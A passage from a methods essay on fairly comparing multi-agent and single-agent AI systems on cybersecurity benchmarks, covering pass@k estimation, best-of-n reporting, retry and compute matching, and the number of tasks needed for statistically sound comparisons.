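The executor's pass@3 is 63.3%. Calculating it from the published success rate of 50% gives 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, which is too high because the tasks differ in difficulty.

In the extreme case of a suite where a system always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, pass@k stays at 50% for every *k*. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the correct general formula, in which *p* is the system's chance on an individual task and E is the average over tasks:

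$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathrm{E}\left[(1-p)^k\right]$$

The mistaken version replaces each task's *p* with the overall average before raising it to the power *k*. That gives a higher result unless all the tasks are equally difficult or *k* is 1.

Using each task's own success rate, *c*/*n*, in the formula looks like a remedy but errs in the other direction, as Chen and colleagues show. A task solved in one run of three would get a pass@3 of 1 − (2/3)³, or 70%, even though one of the three attempts did solve it. The reason is that this version in effect draws three attempts from the record with replacement, so it can draw the same failure twice. Applied to the *Second Look* results, the three methods give:

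| Calculation of pass@3 | Executor | Planner, executor and checker | Team's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the overall success rate | 87.5% | 93.1% | 5.6 points |
| From each task's success rate | 58.1% | 62.1% | 4.0 points |
| With the estimator | 63.3% | 63.3% | None |

Both shortcuts give the team a lead that isn't in the data. The second does so by penalising a system more heavily when more of its successes come from tasks it solves only sometimes.

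The error can be very large for other systems too. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks per attempt on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. If every attempt at every task had an independent 34.4% chance of success, those figures would be 87.9% and 0.5%. An agent with a low average success rate can still solve some tasks very reliably.

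noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports OpenAI's results for SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering without source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four, whereas the shortcut of treating attempts as independent predicts 96.2% within four. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, so GPT-5.6 Sol solved far fewer tasks within four attempts than its successor did on the first.

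The same formula shows why scores rise more slowly as *k* grows. A system is almost certain to solve a task within 20 attempts if its success rate per attempt is 75% or even 25% (99.7%), but it has only an 18% chance if the rate is 1%. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends spending additional attempts on the hardest tasks, because the score at high *k* depends almost entirely on them. The chance of failing every attempt at a single task shrinks exponentially with *k*. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the average over a suite can shrink much more slowly, following a power law, when the suite has enough tasks with success rates close to zero. *More Bang for the Buck* gives the unsolved share as roughly proportional to *k* to the power −α, where α depends on how many such tasks there are. If α is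 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts.

Three attempts per task are too few to distinguish a 1% chance of success from no chance. The 11 tasks that the executor never solved could include some that it would solve in 50 attempts, and the *Second Look* results don't show how the two sides would compare with that many attempts.

### Best-of-n reporting

A developer who makes several attempts and publishes the best result is reporting "best of *n*". The phrase covers different calculations, so readers need to know what the developer selected.

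Bouchari and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of its three runs succeeded, which raised the executor's score from 50.0% to 63.3%. Another method is to run the whole suite three times and report the best complete pass. This usually adds less, because good luck on some tasks in a pass tends to be offset by bad luck on others. Deng and colleagues report a peak of 91% and a mean of 89% for their own system on all 104 XBOW websites. This two-point difference hardly matters when the system leads the best earlier one by 30 points, but many published gains are only a few points.

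Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much choosing which pass to report can raise a score. The best and worst of ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. One agent averaged 23.9% and reached 26.4% on its best pass, so a developer could present a 2.5-point improvement without having changed anything. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which in theory makes it always choose the most likely next token, did not remove the variation. Deng and colleagues used that setting when they compared five earlier systems, but the results still varied, so they reported the best of three trials.

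Temperature also affects how much repeated attempts help. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with 100, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied. A tester comparing a team with a single agent's pass@10 should therefore tune the single agent for ten attempts, using separate practice tasks. Settings that work best for one attempt may produce ten attempts that all fail in the same way.

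Developers sometimes select among scaffolds as well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports the success rate of whichever scaffold did best on FrontierCyber. This suits its purpose of finding out how far a model can get. But a comparison of architectures would be unfair if the tester tried five multi-agent scaffolds and one single-agent scaffold, then reported the best of each.

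The value of *k* varies widely too. Wei and colleagues list evaluations with 5 attempts (NYU CTF Bench), 10 (a government test of OpenAI's o1), 12 (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini) and 30 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet). A multi-agent team's single-attempt score shouldn't appear in the same column as any of these.

Spending limits can also make attempts unequal. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026) states its rules more fully than most papers. Its best security model solved 25 of 33 Cybench challenges in at least one of three attempts, with up to 300 interactions per attempt and $40 per challenge. If the $40 has to cover all three attempts, an expensive first attempt leaves less money for the others. The estimator then no longer applies, because the attempts are not identical. Testers should set the same limit for every attempt and publish the number of successes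 and attempts for each task, so that others can calculate the score they need.

### Retries inside a run

Teams often retry within a run, and pass@k doesn't count these retries. Wei and colleagues describe a hacking agent as two loops. In the inner loop, the agent acts, reads the result and acts again, up to *N* rounds. In the outer loop, the scaffold erases the agent's memory and starts over, up to *k* times. On three CTF suites, they found that raising *N* from 10 to 30 and *k* from 1 to 10 each improved the score, with diminishing returns. More rounds didn't help an agent stuck repeating the same command, though starting over can.

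A scaffold can also combine new attempts with retries. In one of Wei and colleagues' methods, the model reads the record of its failed attempt and rewrites the prompt for the next one. The new attempt starts with an empty record, but its prompt contains lessons from the failure. The attempts therefore aren't independent, and the tester should count the whole sequence as one run with retries.

The single agent needs the same opportunities to retry as the team. That requires a separate count for each kind:

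| Retry in the team's run | What to count | What the single agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| An agent submits a wrong flag and carries on | Submissions by all agents together | The same total, with the same feedback |
| A checker sends back a command | Rejections | As many chances to review and revise its own commands |
| A validation agent tests a finished attack | Validations | The same validator, with the same limit |
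| A new agent takes over with notes | Restarts | As many restarts with its own notes |
| A manager orders more work after an agent has stopped | Instructions to continue | As many prompts to continue |

**Submissions.** *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) describes the standard software for InterCode-CTF as letting an agent that submits a wrong flag refine its approach and try again. The checker therefore gives the agent feedback on its current idea as well as scoring the run, and a team with no limit on submissions could use it to test every guess. *Beyond Success Rate* limits submissions to three and averages three independent runs, which keeps resubmissions separate from repeated runs. The average estimates pass@1, not pass@3 or pass@9.

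In Bouchari and colleagues' study, the full team averaged four rejections in 26 steps on medium tasks. This is far fewer than the study's limit of three rejections per action, which would allow 150 in a run of 50 steps. The study leaves the checker's calls out of its step counts, so the team's average of 24 steps and the executor's 32 aren't comparable measures of work.

Rani and colleagues hand a service from one short-lived agent to the next, using up to ten agents in one of their configurations, and score the whole sequence as one attempt. A single agent's pass@1 is a poor comparison because it allows only one start. The single agent should be tested with up to ten restarts, each with a summary of its earlier work, and separately with up to ten fresh attempts without summaries. The first test measures how much a cleared context and good notes help without a separate supervisor or critic.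 The second is ordinary pass@10, and a team of independent copies should score about the same.

A single agent may declare a task finished or impossible and stop long before its limit. In a multi-agent system, a planner can tell another agent to try again. Anthropic has tested a simple equivalent on ExploitBench, a benchmark for writing exploits. Each model had up to 300 turns. In one of the two variants, the scaffold encouraged the model to continue if it stopped too early and warned it when it was close to the limit. Anthropic ran each variant three times. A tester can do the same for a single agent with a few lines of code, as long as the prompt doesn't give hints about the task or reveal whether the last answer was right.

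Researchers have to set the limits on all these retries before the main experiment. The single agent should have the same limits as the team, and the results should include how many retries each side used. Limiting the single agent to the team's average would be too strict, because that average includes easy tasks that the team solved without retries. Equal limits still don't make token use equal, since ten restarts of a long run use far more tokens than ten restarts of a short one.

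## Giving both sides the same compute

A team of agents can use more compute than a single agent by one measure and less by another. For example, Bouchari and colleagues' team of a planner, an executor and a checker cost less per challenge than their single agent but took longer.

### What to count

Suppose a single agent takes 60 steps on a task. Each step adds 1,000 tokens to its record, 300 written by the model and 700 from tool output. Because the model rereads the record at every call, it reads 1.77 million tokens in all. Suppose instead that three executors take 20 steps each, starting with empty records. Together they write as many tokens as the single agent, but they read 570,000 because their records stay shorter.

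The bill depends on a discount as well. Providers usually charge much less for cached input, which is text that the model has already processed in an earlier call. If new input costs $2 per million tokens, cached input $0.20 and output $10, the single agent costs $0.64 and the three executors $0.40. So the single agent uses the same amount as the executors in output tokens, 1.6 times as much in dollars and three times as much in total tokens. (A real team would also have a planner, whose plans and messages add to all three of the team's figures.)

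| Unit | What it leaves out | Which side it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | Everything the model reads | A single agent with a long record |
| Thinking tokens | Prompts and answers, including those that agents pass to each other | Teams that communicate a lot |
| All tokens, at equal weight | The discount on cached input | Teams whose agents have short records |
| Dollars | Any gap between the price and the computing behind it | The side that uses cheaper models |
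| Steps | The length of each step, and model calls that issue no command | Teams with planners and checkers |
| Elapsed time | The number of agents working at once | Teams that work in parallel |

Dollar cost at a fixed price list is probably the best single unit, because it counts cached input at less than full weight. It is also the only practical choice when a team mixes expensive and cheap models. Because prices change, the tester should also publish each side's token counts for new input, cached input and output, so that anyone can recalculate the result.

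The token count has to include every agent in the team. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study of single agents on seven benchmarks, counts the input, output and reasoning tokens of the model under test but not those of the language models that grade it. Excluding the graders is reasonable because they don't affect the run, but a checker inside a team does, so its tokens have to be included.

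Limits in steps or hours are hard to compare with limits in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs to convert some published limits into tokens. A limit of 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, came to about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn. Most of that is presumably history that the model rereads, so agents with shorter histories would get many more turns from the same budget.

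### Matched caps

The simplest design gives both sides the same compute limit per run. The limit has to apply to the team as a whole, because if each of three agents gets as much as the single agent, the team has three times the compute.

Equal token caps don't lead to equal token use, because many runs end before they reach the limit. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 30 million tokens per run on SWE-Bench Pro. When the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct, only 0.3% of runs reached that limit. The model solved the task in 69% of runs, and the scaffold stopped the other 31% because the model kept submitting the same answer.

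A planner that keeps generating new tasks might use far more of the same allowance than a single agent does. If the planner's team wins, the result is useful to someone choosing between the two systems who can give either one the full allowance. But it doesn't show whether the team won because its agents cooperated or because it ran for longer.

### Matched spending

Under matched spending, both sides actually use the same amount of compute on a task. Running the team first and cutting the single agent off at the amount the team used is unfair to the single agent, because the team stops when it finds the flag.

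Stopping the single agent once it has used as many tokens as the team did on the same task biases the comparison toward the team. Suppose the two systems are identical and always find the flag eventually, but the number of tokens they need varies at random. The team runs until it succeeds, so it scores 100%. The single agent needs fewer tokens than the team only half the time, so it scores 50%. Stopping the single agent at the team's *average* token use has the same flaw, because the single agent fails whenever it needs more than the average, while the team's longer runs still count as successes.

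A better method is to adjust the single agent's cap until its average compute use, including runs that stop early, equals the team's. Two identical systems would then have the same cap and the same expected score. If the single agent stops early however high the cap is, the scaffold can prompt it to continue or start a fresh attempt.

The tester should match compute separately for each task, or at least for each group of similar tasks. A team might average 1 million tokens on easy tasks and 8 million on hard ones. A single agent given 4.5 million tokens for every task would have more than it needs on the easy ones and only slightly more than half the team's compute on the hard ones, where a difference is most likely to appear.

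### Success plotted against budget

Instead of choosing one budget, the tester can measure success at many. This doesn't require a new experiment for each budget. McFadyen and colleagues run every attempt up to a high cap and record how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. The success rate at budget *t* is then

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

where *N* is the number of runs, $s_i$ is 1 if run *i* succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $\kappa_i$ is the number of tokens it needed. The bold 1 equals one if the run succeeded within the budget and zero otherwise. For example, if four runs find the flag after 0.4, 0.9, 2.5 and 7 million tokens and a fifth never does, the success rate is 40% at 1 million, 60% at 3 million and 80% at 10 million.

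Plotting success rate against token budget gives a curve for each side. The vertical distance between the curves is the difference in success rate at the same budget, and the horizontal distance is how many more tokens the single agent needs to match the team. If the team reaches 60% with 2 million tokens and the single agent reaches it with 3 million, the team is more efficient, but a single agent can get the same result with 50% more tokens.

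The method assumes that an agent with a cap of 10 million tokens spends its first million as it would with a cap of 1 million. This may be false for a team. A planner that is told its budget might start with a broad survey when it has 10 million tokens, but target one weakness immediately when it has 1 million. The tester needs to run such a system separately at a few budgets.

A curve isn't always necessary. In a note on metrics of model ability, METR (2026) advises that a raw score is fine if performance hardly changes with spending, given a reasonable budget. If additional spending brings high returns, the metric has to account for it. To check for a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues take the rise in score over the last doubling of the budget and divide it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, to get a rate per tenfold increase. They count a rate below one percentage point as a plateau. A score that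 climbs from 70% to 73% over the last doubling is rising at about 10 points per tenfold increase, well above that threshold.

Hacking tasks tend to fail this check. On 71 of AISI's CTF tasks, the performance curves of all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still rising at 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, measures the length of task, in hours of expert work, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14.

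The same work compared tasks by the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve them. This minimum rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. A low token cap therefore rules out the longest tasks first for both sides, and those may be the tasks with the most work for a team to divide.

### One long run or three short ones

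Suppose a team of agents uses 3 million tokens per task. A single agent can spend the same amount on one run of 3 million tokens or on three separate runs of 1 million, with the task counted as solved if any run succeeds. The better choice depends on the tasks. In the invented suite below, half the tasks are short puzzles that need the right idea, and half are attacks that take about 2 million tokens. A run of 1 million tokens has a 40% chance of solving each puzzle and a 2% chance of completing each attack.

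| | One run of 3 million | Three runs of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Short puzzles | 50% | 78% |
| Long attacks | 60% | 6% |
| Whole suite | 55% | 42% |

If the team solves 60% of the suite, it leads the three short runs by 18 points and the long run by only 5. The long run is the fair comparison, because anyone with 3 million tokens for a single agent would choose it. On a suite of only puzzles, the fair comparison would be the three short runs, because the long run would make the team look better than it is.

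The tester should make this choice on practice tasks, like any other choice of baseline. The practice tasks may also show that different options work best for different categories. In this example, an agent that made three short runs on puzzles and one long run on attacks would solve 69% of the suite, more than the team solves.

McFadyen and colleagues measured the trade-off on five benchmarks, none of them about security. They compared one long run with ten short ones at the same total budget, averaged over six models:

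| Benchmark | Total tokens | One long run | Ten short runs | Short runs pull ahead at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
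| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Splitting the budget helped most on the two benchmarks where the model only answers questions. On the other three, where the model uses tools over many steps, short runs did better only near the top of the tested range. Hacking is more like these three, especially TerminalBench. Newer models gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, although that result comes from only 12 problems.

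*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a conference paper, offers an explanation. For a given task, the number of tokens an agent needs to succeed varies little from run to run on a logarithmic scale. The task therefore has a rough minimum length, and several runs shorter than that can't replace one that is long enough. AISI's cyber range The Last Ones is an extreme case. No model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so three runs of 10 million tokens would all have failed at that time.

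### How far tokens alone go on attack ranges

In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on two of AISI's ranges, a corporate network with 32 steps and an industrial control system with 7. Progress rose log-linearly with tokens, so each tenfold increase in the budget added about the same number of steps. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased progress by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Raising the budget required no technical skill from the person running the model.

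This gives a rough idea of how far ahead a team could get just by using more tokens. On the corporate network, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. If the 59% gain applied to this model, it would complete about 15.6 steps with 100 million, or 5.8 more. On a log-linear curve, tripling the tokens gives log₁₀ 3, or 48%, of the gain from a tenfold increase. A team that used 30 million tokens could therefore finish 2.8 steps ahead of a single agent that used 10 million, even if its agents gained nothing from cooperating.

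The log-linear pattern can't continue forever, since the range has only 32 steps. McFadyen and colleagues' later data for the same range include five models with up to 100 million tokens. Three were still improving at that limit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and the much stronger Mythos Preview at a high one. For a model like Sonnet 4.5, extra tokens do little for a single agent, so a good team would have a real chance to get further.

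Folkerts and colleagues measured how many steps of an attack each run completed. Even the best run completed only 22 of the 32 steps, so using more tokens led to further partial progress but not to a takeover of the network.

### Matched thinking tokens on question answering

Two broader studies compare teams with single agents under some form of equal compute. Neither is about security.

Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela's *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* includes a theoretical argument that one agent should do at least as well as a team. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages a team's agents pass to one another.

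1. The team produces *M* from *C*, perhaps with some randomness. Anyone who already knows *C* therefore learns nothing more about *Y* from *M*.
2. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, says that processing data cannot add information about something else. So $I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$, where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.
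3. Any method of guessing the answer from *M* is also open to someone who has *C*. They can generate the messages themselves and then apply the same method.
4. The lowest possible error rate with *C* is therefore no higher than the lowest possible error rate with *M*.

The proof is sound, but it compares the best possible use of *C* with the best possible use of *M*. Real models can overlook a fact in the middle of a long context or follow an irrelevant one. Tran and Kiela represent the context a model effectively uses as a degraded version, $\tilde{C}$. The theorem guarantees that *C* contains at least as much information as *M*, but this may not be true of $\tilde{C}$. A team that filters and organises the material well could therefore outperform a single agent.

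The proof also doesn't mention tokens, so it can't show how much thinking either side needs. Like the proof in *PACE*, it leaves out the new evidence hacking agents get from running commands.

Tran and Kiela tested four models on two sets of multi-step questions, with the same cap on thinking tokens for both sides. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, each worker passes its result to the next, and a final agent writes the answer. In the debate team, two agents answer, criticise each other and leave the final answer to a third. The average scores were:

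| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

A cap of 100 tokens leaves no room for useful reasoning. The teams may have led at that cap because it didn't count the text their agents passed to each other. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent was ahead, but by 10,000 the debate team had almost caught up. The results show that debate has no advantage at the higher caps, but they don't show that it does harm.

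With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two sides had the same cap of 1,000 tokens but used different amounts. The single agent's visible reasoning averaged between 217 and 286 tokens, depending on which side got the question right, and the sequential team's averaged between 483 and 565. The single agent therefore won with about half the visible reasoning, which strengthens the result, though Gemini's reported thinking is only approximate. With the open model Qwen3, the two sides used similar amounts and the single agent still won.

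Tran and Kiela also damaged the text that Qwen3 received, with a cap of 1,000 tokens, and compared the single agent with the sequential team. When they replaced 30% of the words or word parts with random ones, the single agent led. At 50% the gap was smaller, and at 70% the team was clearly better. Masking the text produced a similar reversal, but deleting parts of it did not. When they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent stayed ahead throughout.

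The single agent handled irrelevant material better than other kinds of damage, which should weaken developers' common argument that hacking needs a team because a single agent gets overwhelmed by tool output. The team did better when the text was badly corrupted, which is perhaps closer to a record full of faulty summaries. However, adding a few sentences is a mild test compared with hours of scanner output.

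### When a strong single agent stops gaining from a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on tasks that require tools and many steps. The teams were independent agents whose answers a program joins together, a centralised team with an orchestrator, a decentralised team whose members debate, and a hybrid of the last two. The researchers ran nine models in these five architectures on six benchmarks. This gave 260 configurations instead of 270, because one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks.

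| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised | About 55%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised | About 21%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | 27.8%, centralised |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | 44.4%, independent |
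| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | 17.0%, independent |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised | About 56%, independent |

The records of the runs help explain the two extremes. In the finance tasks, one agent could study news and regulation, another a company's official filings and a third its operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft means looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting, in that order. The team of agents gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, even though every agent could already see the inventory, and used much of its budget on messages.

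Independent agents did worst on five of the six benchmarks, but this is weak evidence of how well repeated attempts at a hacking task would do, because the program joined the agents' answers without choosing among them. In a hacking task, a flag checker identifies the successful attempt.

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. This threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls it a "practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

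The 45% threshold is loose even as a practical rule. It comes from dividing two regression coefficients, one of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other loses significance once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. The regression also includes results from the two benchmarks that Kim and colleagues use to check the threshold. There are clear exceptions too. On the finance tasks, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% as single agents, slightly above the threshold, but 79% in centralised teams. On Terminal-Bench, single agents scored well below the threshold, yet no type of team improved the score by more than a point.

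The study's claim to equal compute also needs qualification, because the design came closer to matching the limits on compute than the compute used. Both sides had the same maximum number of iterations, and Kim and colleagues say that they matched total reasoning tokens. But single agents averaged 7.2 turns, while teams averaged between 11.4 and 44.3. Centralised teams had almost the same overall success rate as single agents but less than a third as many successes per token, so they must have used about three times as many tokens.

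This casts more doubt on the gains than on the losses. The 28-point gain in finance may come partly from doing more work, whereas the teams in PlanCraft did worse despite taking more turns. Terminal-Bench is the most relevant of the six to hacking, because its agents work at a command line and some of its tasks concern security. Its results are largely inconclusive, because each configuration was tested on only 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 points.

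### When equal compute is the wrong test

Some people care more about time than tokens. A player in a two-day CTF contest, or a company that has to find a flaw before attackers do, may gladly use three times as many tokens to finish in a third of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that parallel designs can finish faster by using more total compute. Comparing such a team with one agent that works through the same number of tokens in sequence would ignore the speed the team was built for.

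Like the members of a team, separate single agents can run in parallel. If a team of three has an hour, the fair comparison is with three unconnected agents that have an hour each, working on the same task or on separate parts of the target. The team's speed is evidence of cooperation only if the team outperforms those agents.

Others want to know the most a model can do, whatever the cost. This is the main concern when a developer tests whether a model is dangerous. In the conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the AI researcher Noam Brown argues that scores at a single budget hide safety-relevant trends, because long reasoning, scaffolds and multi-agent methods all raise performance as spending increases. He proposes plotting performance against compute and testing at realistic high levels of spending. If a single agent levels off at 60% and a team continues to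 75%, a comparison at a small equal budget could miss the team's higher maximum.

This is a good reason to extend the comparison to larger budgets, but not to drop the control for compute. To show that a team has a higher ceiling, the tester has to show that the single agent has stopped improving, both with longer runs and with more attempts. Few hacking comparisons could show this at ordinary budgets, given that single agents were still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's CTF tasks.

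Such runs are expensive mainly because a comparison needs many of them. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI reports that runs limited to 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 70 tasks would cost $3,500 for each configuration. Shorter runs can help with some questions. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* reports that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. But it also found that the additional tasks newer models can solve are hard to predict, so short runs may not show which of two systems would get further with more tokens.

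For an attacker or a company with a limited budget, cost per success may be more useful than the ceiling or the score at equal compute. Irregular proposed this measure, which divides the total cost of all attempts, including failures, by the number of successes. In AISI and Irregular's tests, cost per success was high at small budgets, where few runs succeeded, then fell, and eventually rose again as failing runs wasted more tokens. A team and a single agent can reach their lowest cost per success at different budgets, so the tester should find the minimum for each and compare the two.

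## How many tasks and runs are needed

At $10 per run, $3,500 buys five runs on each of 70 hacking tasks or one run on each of 350. The second option usually measures a system's score much more precisely, because repeating the same tasks doesn't reduce the variation that comes from which tasks were chosen.

### Two sources of chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a suite as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar tasks. A score can then be too high for two reasons: the suite may happen to contain tasks that suit the system, or the runs may happen to go well. With *n* tasks and *K* runs of each, the variance of the average score is

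$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{task}} + \frac{V_{\text{run}}}{K}\right)$$

Here $V_{\text{task}}$ measures how much the system's true success rate differs between tasks, and $V_{\text{run}}$ measures how much the outcome varies between runs of the same task. Adding runs per task shrinks only the $V_{\text{run}}$ term, while adding tasks shrinks both terms.

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. With one run per task, it is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the score and *n* is the number of tasks. Claude-code solved 19 of the 30 tasks in its single pass in the *Second Look* study, so its standard error is √(0.633 × 0.367/30), or about 9 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true score could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 81%.

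Running each task three times would help less than one might expect. In the same study, the single executor had mixed results on only 7 of the 30 tasks. Its results put $V_{\text{run}}$ at about 0.08 and $V_{\text{task}}$ at about 0.18, which gives the following standard errors:

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, one run each | 30 | 9.3 points |
| 30 tasks, three runs each | 90 | 8.3 points |
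| 30 tasks, unlimited runs | – | 7.7 points |
| 90 tasks, one run each | 90 | 5.3 points |

Lowering the model's temperature to make its runs more alike doesn't solve the problem. Miller shows that this can turn variation between runs into variation between tasks. A model that solves one task 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may start always solving the first and never solving the second. Lowering the temperature can also change the score. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero.

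Even a correctly calculated confidence interval somewhat understates the uncertainty about performance on other tasks, because designers of hacking benchmarks choose challenges that are easy to package and score rather than sampling them at random.

### Detecting a 10-point difference

Suppose a team of agents has a true success rate of 55% and a single agent 45%. The tester wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the experiment will detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each side faces its own separate sample of tasks, with one run per task, the number of tasks each side needs is

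$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The result is about 390 tasks for each system, nearly ten times Cybench's 40.

Giving both sides the same tasks is much more efficient, because a hard task then lowers both scores. What matters is how often the two sides disagree, with one solving the task and the other failing it. If *D* is the share of tasks on which they disagree and *d* is the difference in their success rates, the tester needs

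$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{D} + 0.84\sqrt{D-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

If the team solves 15% of tasks that the single agent fails, and the single agent solves 5% that the team fails, detecting the difference takes about 155 tasks. NYU CTF Bench, FrontierCyber, ExploitGym and CyberGym are large enough. On Cybench, the same experiment would have less than a 30% chance of detecting the difference. He et al. note that multi-machine scenarios take so much work to build that there are too few for reliable statistical comparisons.

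Repeated runs are more useful in a paired comparison than in measuring one system's score, because task difficulty largely cancels out and much of the remaining variation is chance. Two runs of the *Second Look* executor disagree on about 16% of tasks. If both systems vary that much, running each one five times per task would reduce the number of tasks needed from about 155 to about 50, and ten times would reduce it to about 40. The total number of runs would rise from 310 to roughly 500 and 800, respectively, so adding tasks takes fewer runs when more tasks are available. The lower task counts also assume that the team's advantage is fairly even across tasks. Repetition helps less if the team does much better on some tasks and worse on others.

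Detecting a very small difference takes many runs per task, even on a large suite. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports Bjarnason and colleagues' calculation that, with 500 software repair tasks, it takes about nine runs per task to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain. These figures appear to account only for random variation between runs. That many runs can show whether a system is better on those 500 tasks, but it is harder to show that it is better on tasks of that kind in general.

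### Three ways to analyse paired results

**McNemar's test** needs one yes-or-no result per side on each task.

1. Set aside the tasks that both sides solved and those that both failed.
2. Count the remaining tasks that only the team solved and those that only the single agent solved.
3. If the sides are equally good, each of these tasks is a coin toss. Calculate the chance of a split at least as uneven as the real one, in either direction.

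Suppose a multi-agent and a single-agent system get different results on 8 of Cybench's 40 challenges. If the multi-agent system solves seven of those and the single-agent system solves the other one, the multi-agent system leads by 15 percentage points. But if the two systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur 7% of the time by chance. The difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if one system solved all eight.

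The same test applies to D-CIPHER's published lead. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, D-CIPHER solved 38 of 200 challenges and the benchmark's original agent solved 26. Whether this gain of 12 is statistically significant depends on how many challenges only one of the two systems solved, which can't be determined from the two scores alone. The gain is significant if there were 30 such challenges (21 solved only by D-CIPHER and 9 only by the original agent), but not if there were 40 (26 and 14).

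**The task-level bootstrap** can use several runs per task.

1. Put each task's results from both sides together in one bundle.
2. Draw as many bundles at random as there are tasks, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate the team's lead on this new set.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The middle 95% of the leads is the interval.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple designs, because the ordinary formula applied to each task's difference gives much the same answer. But both methods can fail on small suites. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that the usual error bars suit benchmarks with thousands of examples but don't estimate uncertainty adequately on small, specialised ones. In an extreme case, Claude Mythos Preview got a perfect score on AISI's six longest tasks, so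 both the formula and the bootstrap give a standard error of zero. A Wilson interval, which is designed to work near 0% and 100%, runs from 61% to 100%.

**A mixed-effects model** estimates the difficulty of every task and the team's advantage together:

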